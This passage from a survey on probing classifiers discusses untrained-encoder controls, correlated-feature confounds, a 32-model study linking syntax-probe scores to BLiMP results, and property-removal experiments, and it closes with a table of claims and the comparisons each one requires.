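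They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, in which one string follows from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the trained LSTM's vectors well above chance. Smaller LSTMs did the task just as well, and *c* was harder to detect from their vectors. A probe could probably detect *c* from an untrained LSTM's vectors too, since a random recurrent state retains traces of its inputs. Without a comparison to an untrained LSTM, it is unclear whether training made *c* easier or harder to detect.

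A gain can also come from a different property that correlates with the labels. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found, in experiments with known features, that probes beat chance even on vectors that lacked the feature being probed. Their accuracy rose as the missing feature became more correlated with another feature. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) reported near-perfect probes for the gender and number of nouns. After testing them on data that included altered versions of the sentences, it concluded that such probes overestimate how well the vectors predict these features.

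### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If syntax probes measure the knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

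They trained three probes to recover parse trees: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's embedding from its vectors in later layers. They then tested how well each model's probe score predicted its overall accuracy on BLiMP.

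| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with 10 more points of tree accuracy would score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and this relationship is not statistically significant. For individual phenomena, the only significant relationship was for matching words such as *herself* to the noun they refer to, and only with two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe produced a similar one. That probe learned only to recover distances between static word vectors, but its scores predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

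Comparing individual sentences showed little connection between the probe's success and the model's. On four difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe had found the link most relevant to the choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. If their results were unrelated and each succeeded half the time, they would agree in 50% of sentences.

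These results count against using probe scores to rank pretrained models by their grammar, but they don't show that the scores are unrelated to learning. With only 32 models, all pretrained, the study could easily miss a modest relationship. Untrained copies would choose the grammatical sentence about half the time and should have much lower tree scores, so including them would probably produce a strong correlation. That correlation would show only that pretraining improves both grammatical choices and tree scores, not that one explains the other.

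### Removing a property

Removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring the effect on its predictions gives more direct evidence that the model uses that property. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, did this with parts of speech and names. In one of their methods, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used from BERT's vectors, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common label. They then retrained only the layer that predicts missing words and measured how much its loss had risen.

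They also prove that the loss must rise when a representation loses all information about labels that are closely enough tied to the text. They measure this tie by

ρ = *H*(labels) / *H*(text),

the entropy of the labels divided by that of the text. In their experiments, the loss rose more for properties with a higher ρ.

The proof covers any labels that the text determines, however arbitrary. It applies to Hewitt and Liang's random tags, for example, because removing all information about them would also remove information about which words the text contains. A rise in loss therefore shows that the model depended on the information that was lost, which may not be the grammatical category itself. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the rise with the effect of removing arbitrary labels with the same ρ.

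### Claims and the comparisons they need

Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish between whether a model does learn a property, whether it can, and whether it needs to for its task. Comparing pretrained and untrained encoders helps answer whether a particular model did. One clear success shows that an architecture can learn the property, but a match with an untrained encoder doesn't show that it can't, because other training might succeed. Whether the task requires the property is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the training data or the model. The table lists common claims and the comparison each one needs.

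| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can predict the property from the vectors | held-out accuracy against always guessing the most frequent label |
| The probe uses more than word identity | one fixed vector per word type, including tests on unfamiliar and ambiguous words |
| Pretraining made the property easier to read | many fully random copies with the same probe and labels, at several training-set sizes |
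| The trained contextual weights made it easier to read | both the pretrained embeddings alone and random-layer encoders |
| The architecture supplies the feature | an untrained encoder against simple input features of the same width, and against other untrained architectures |
| Pretraining added nothing that probes can read | untrained copies that still match with few labels, several kinds of probe and unfamiliar words |
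| The training task requires the property | the same model trained on data in which the property can't help |
| The model uses the property | removing or changing the property, against doing the same with arbitrary labels equally tied to the text |
| Probe scores predict grammatical performance | scores and behaviour across many pretrained models, with a non-syntactic probe as a control |
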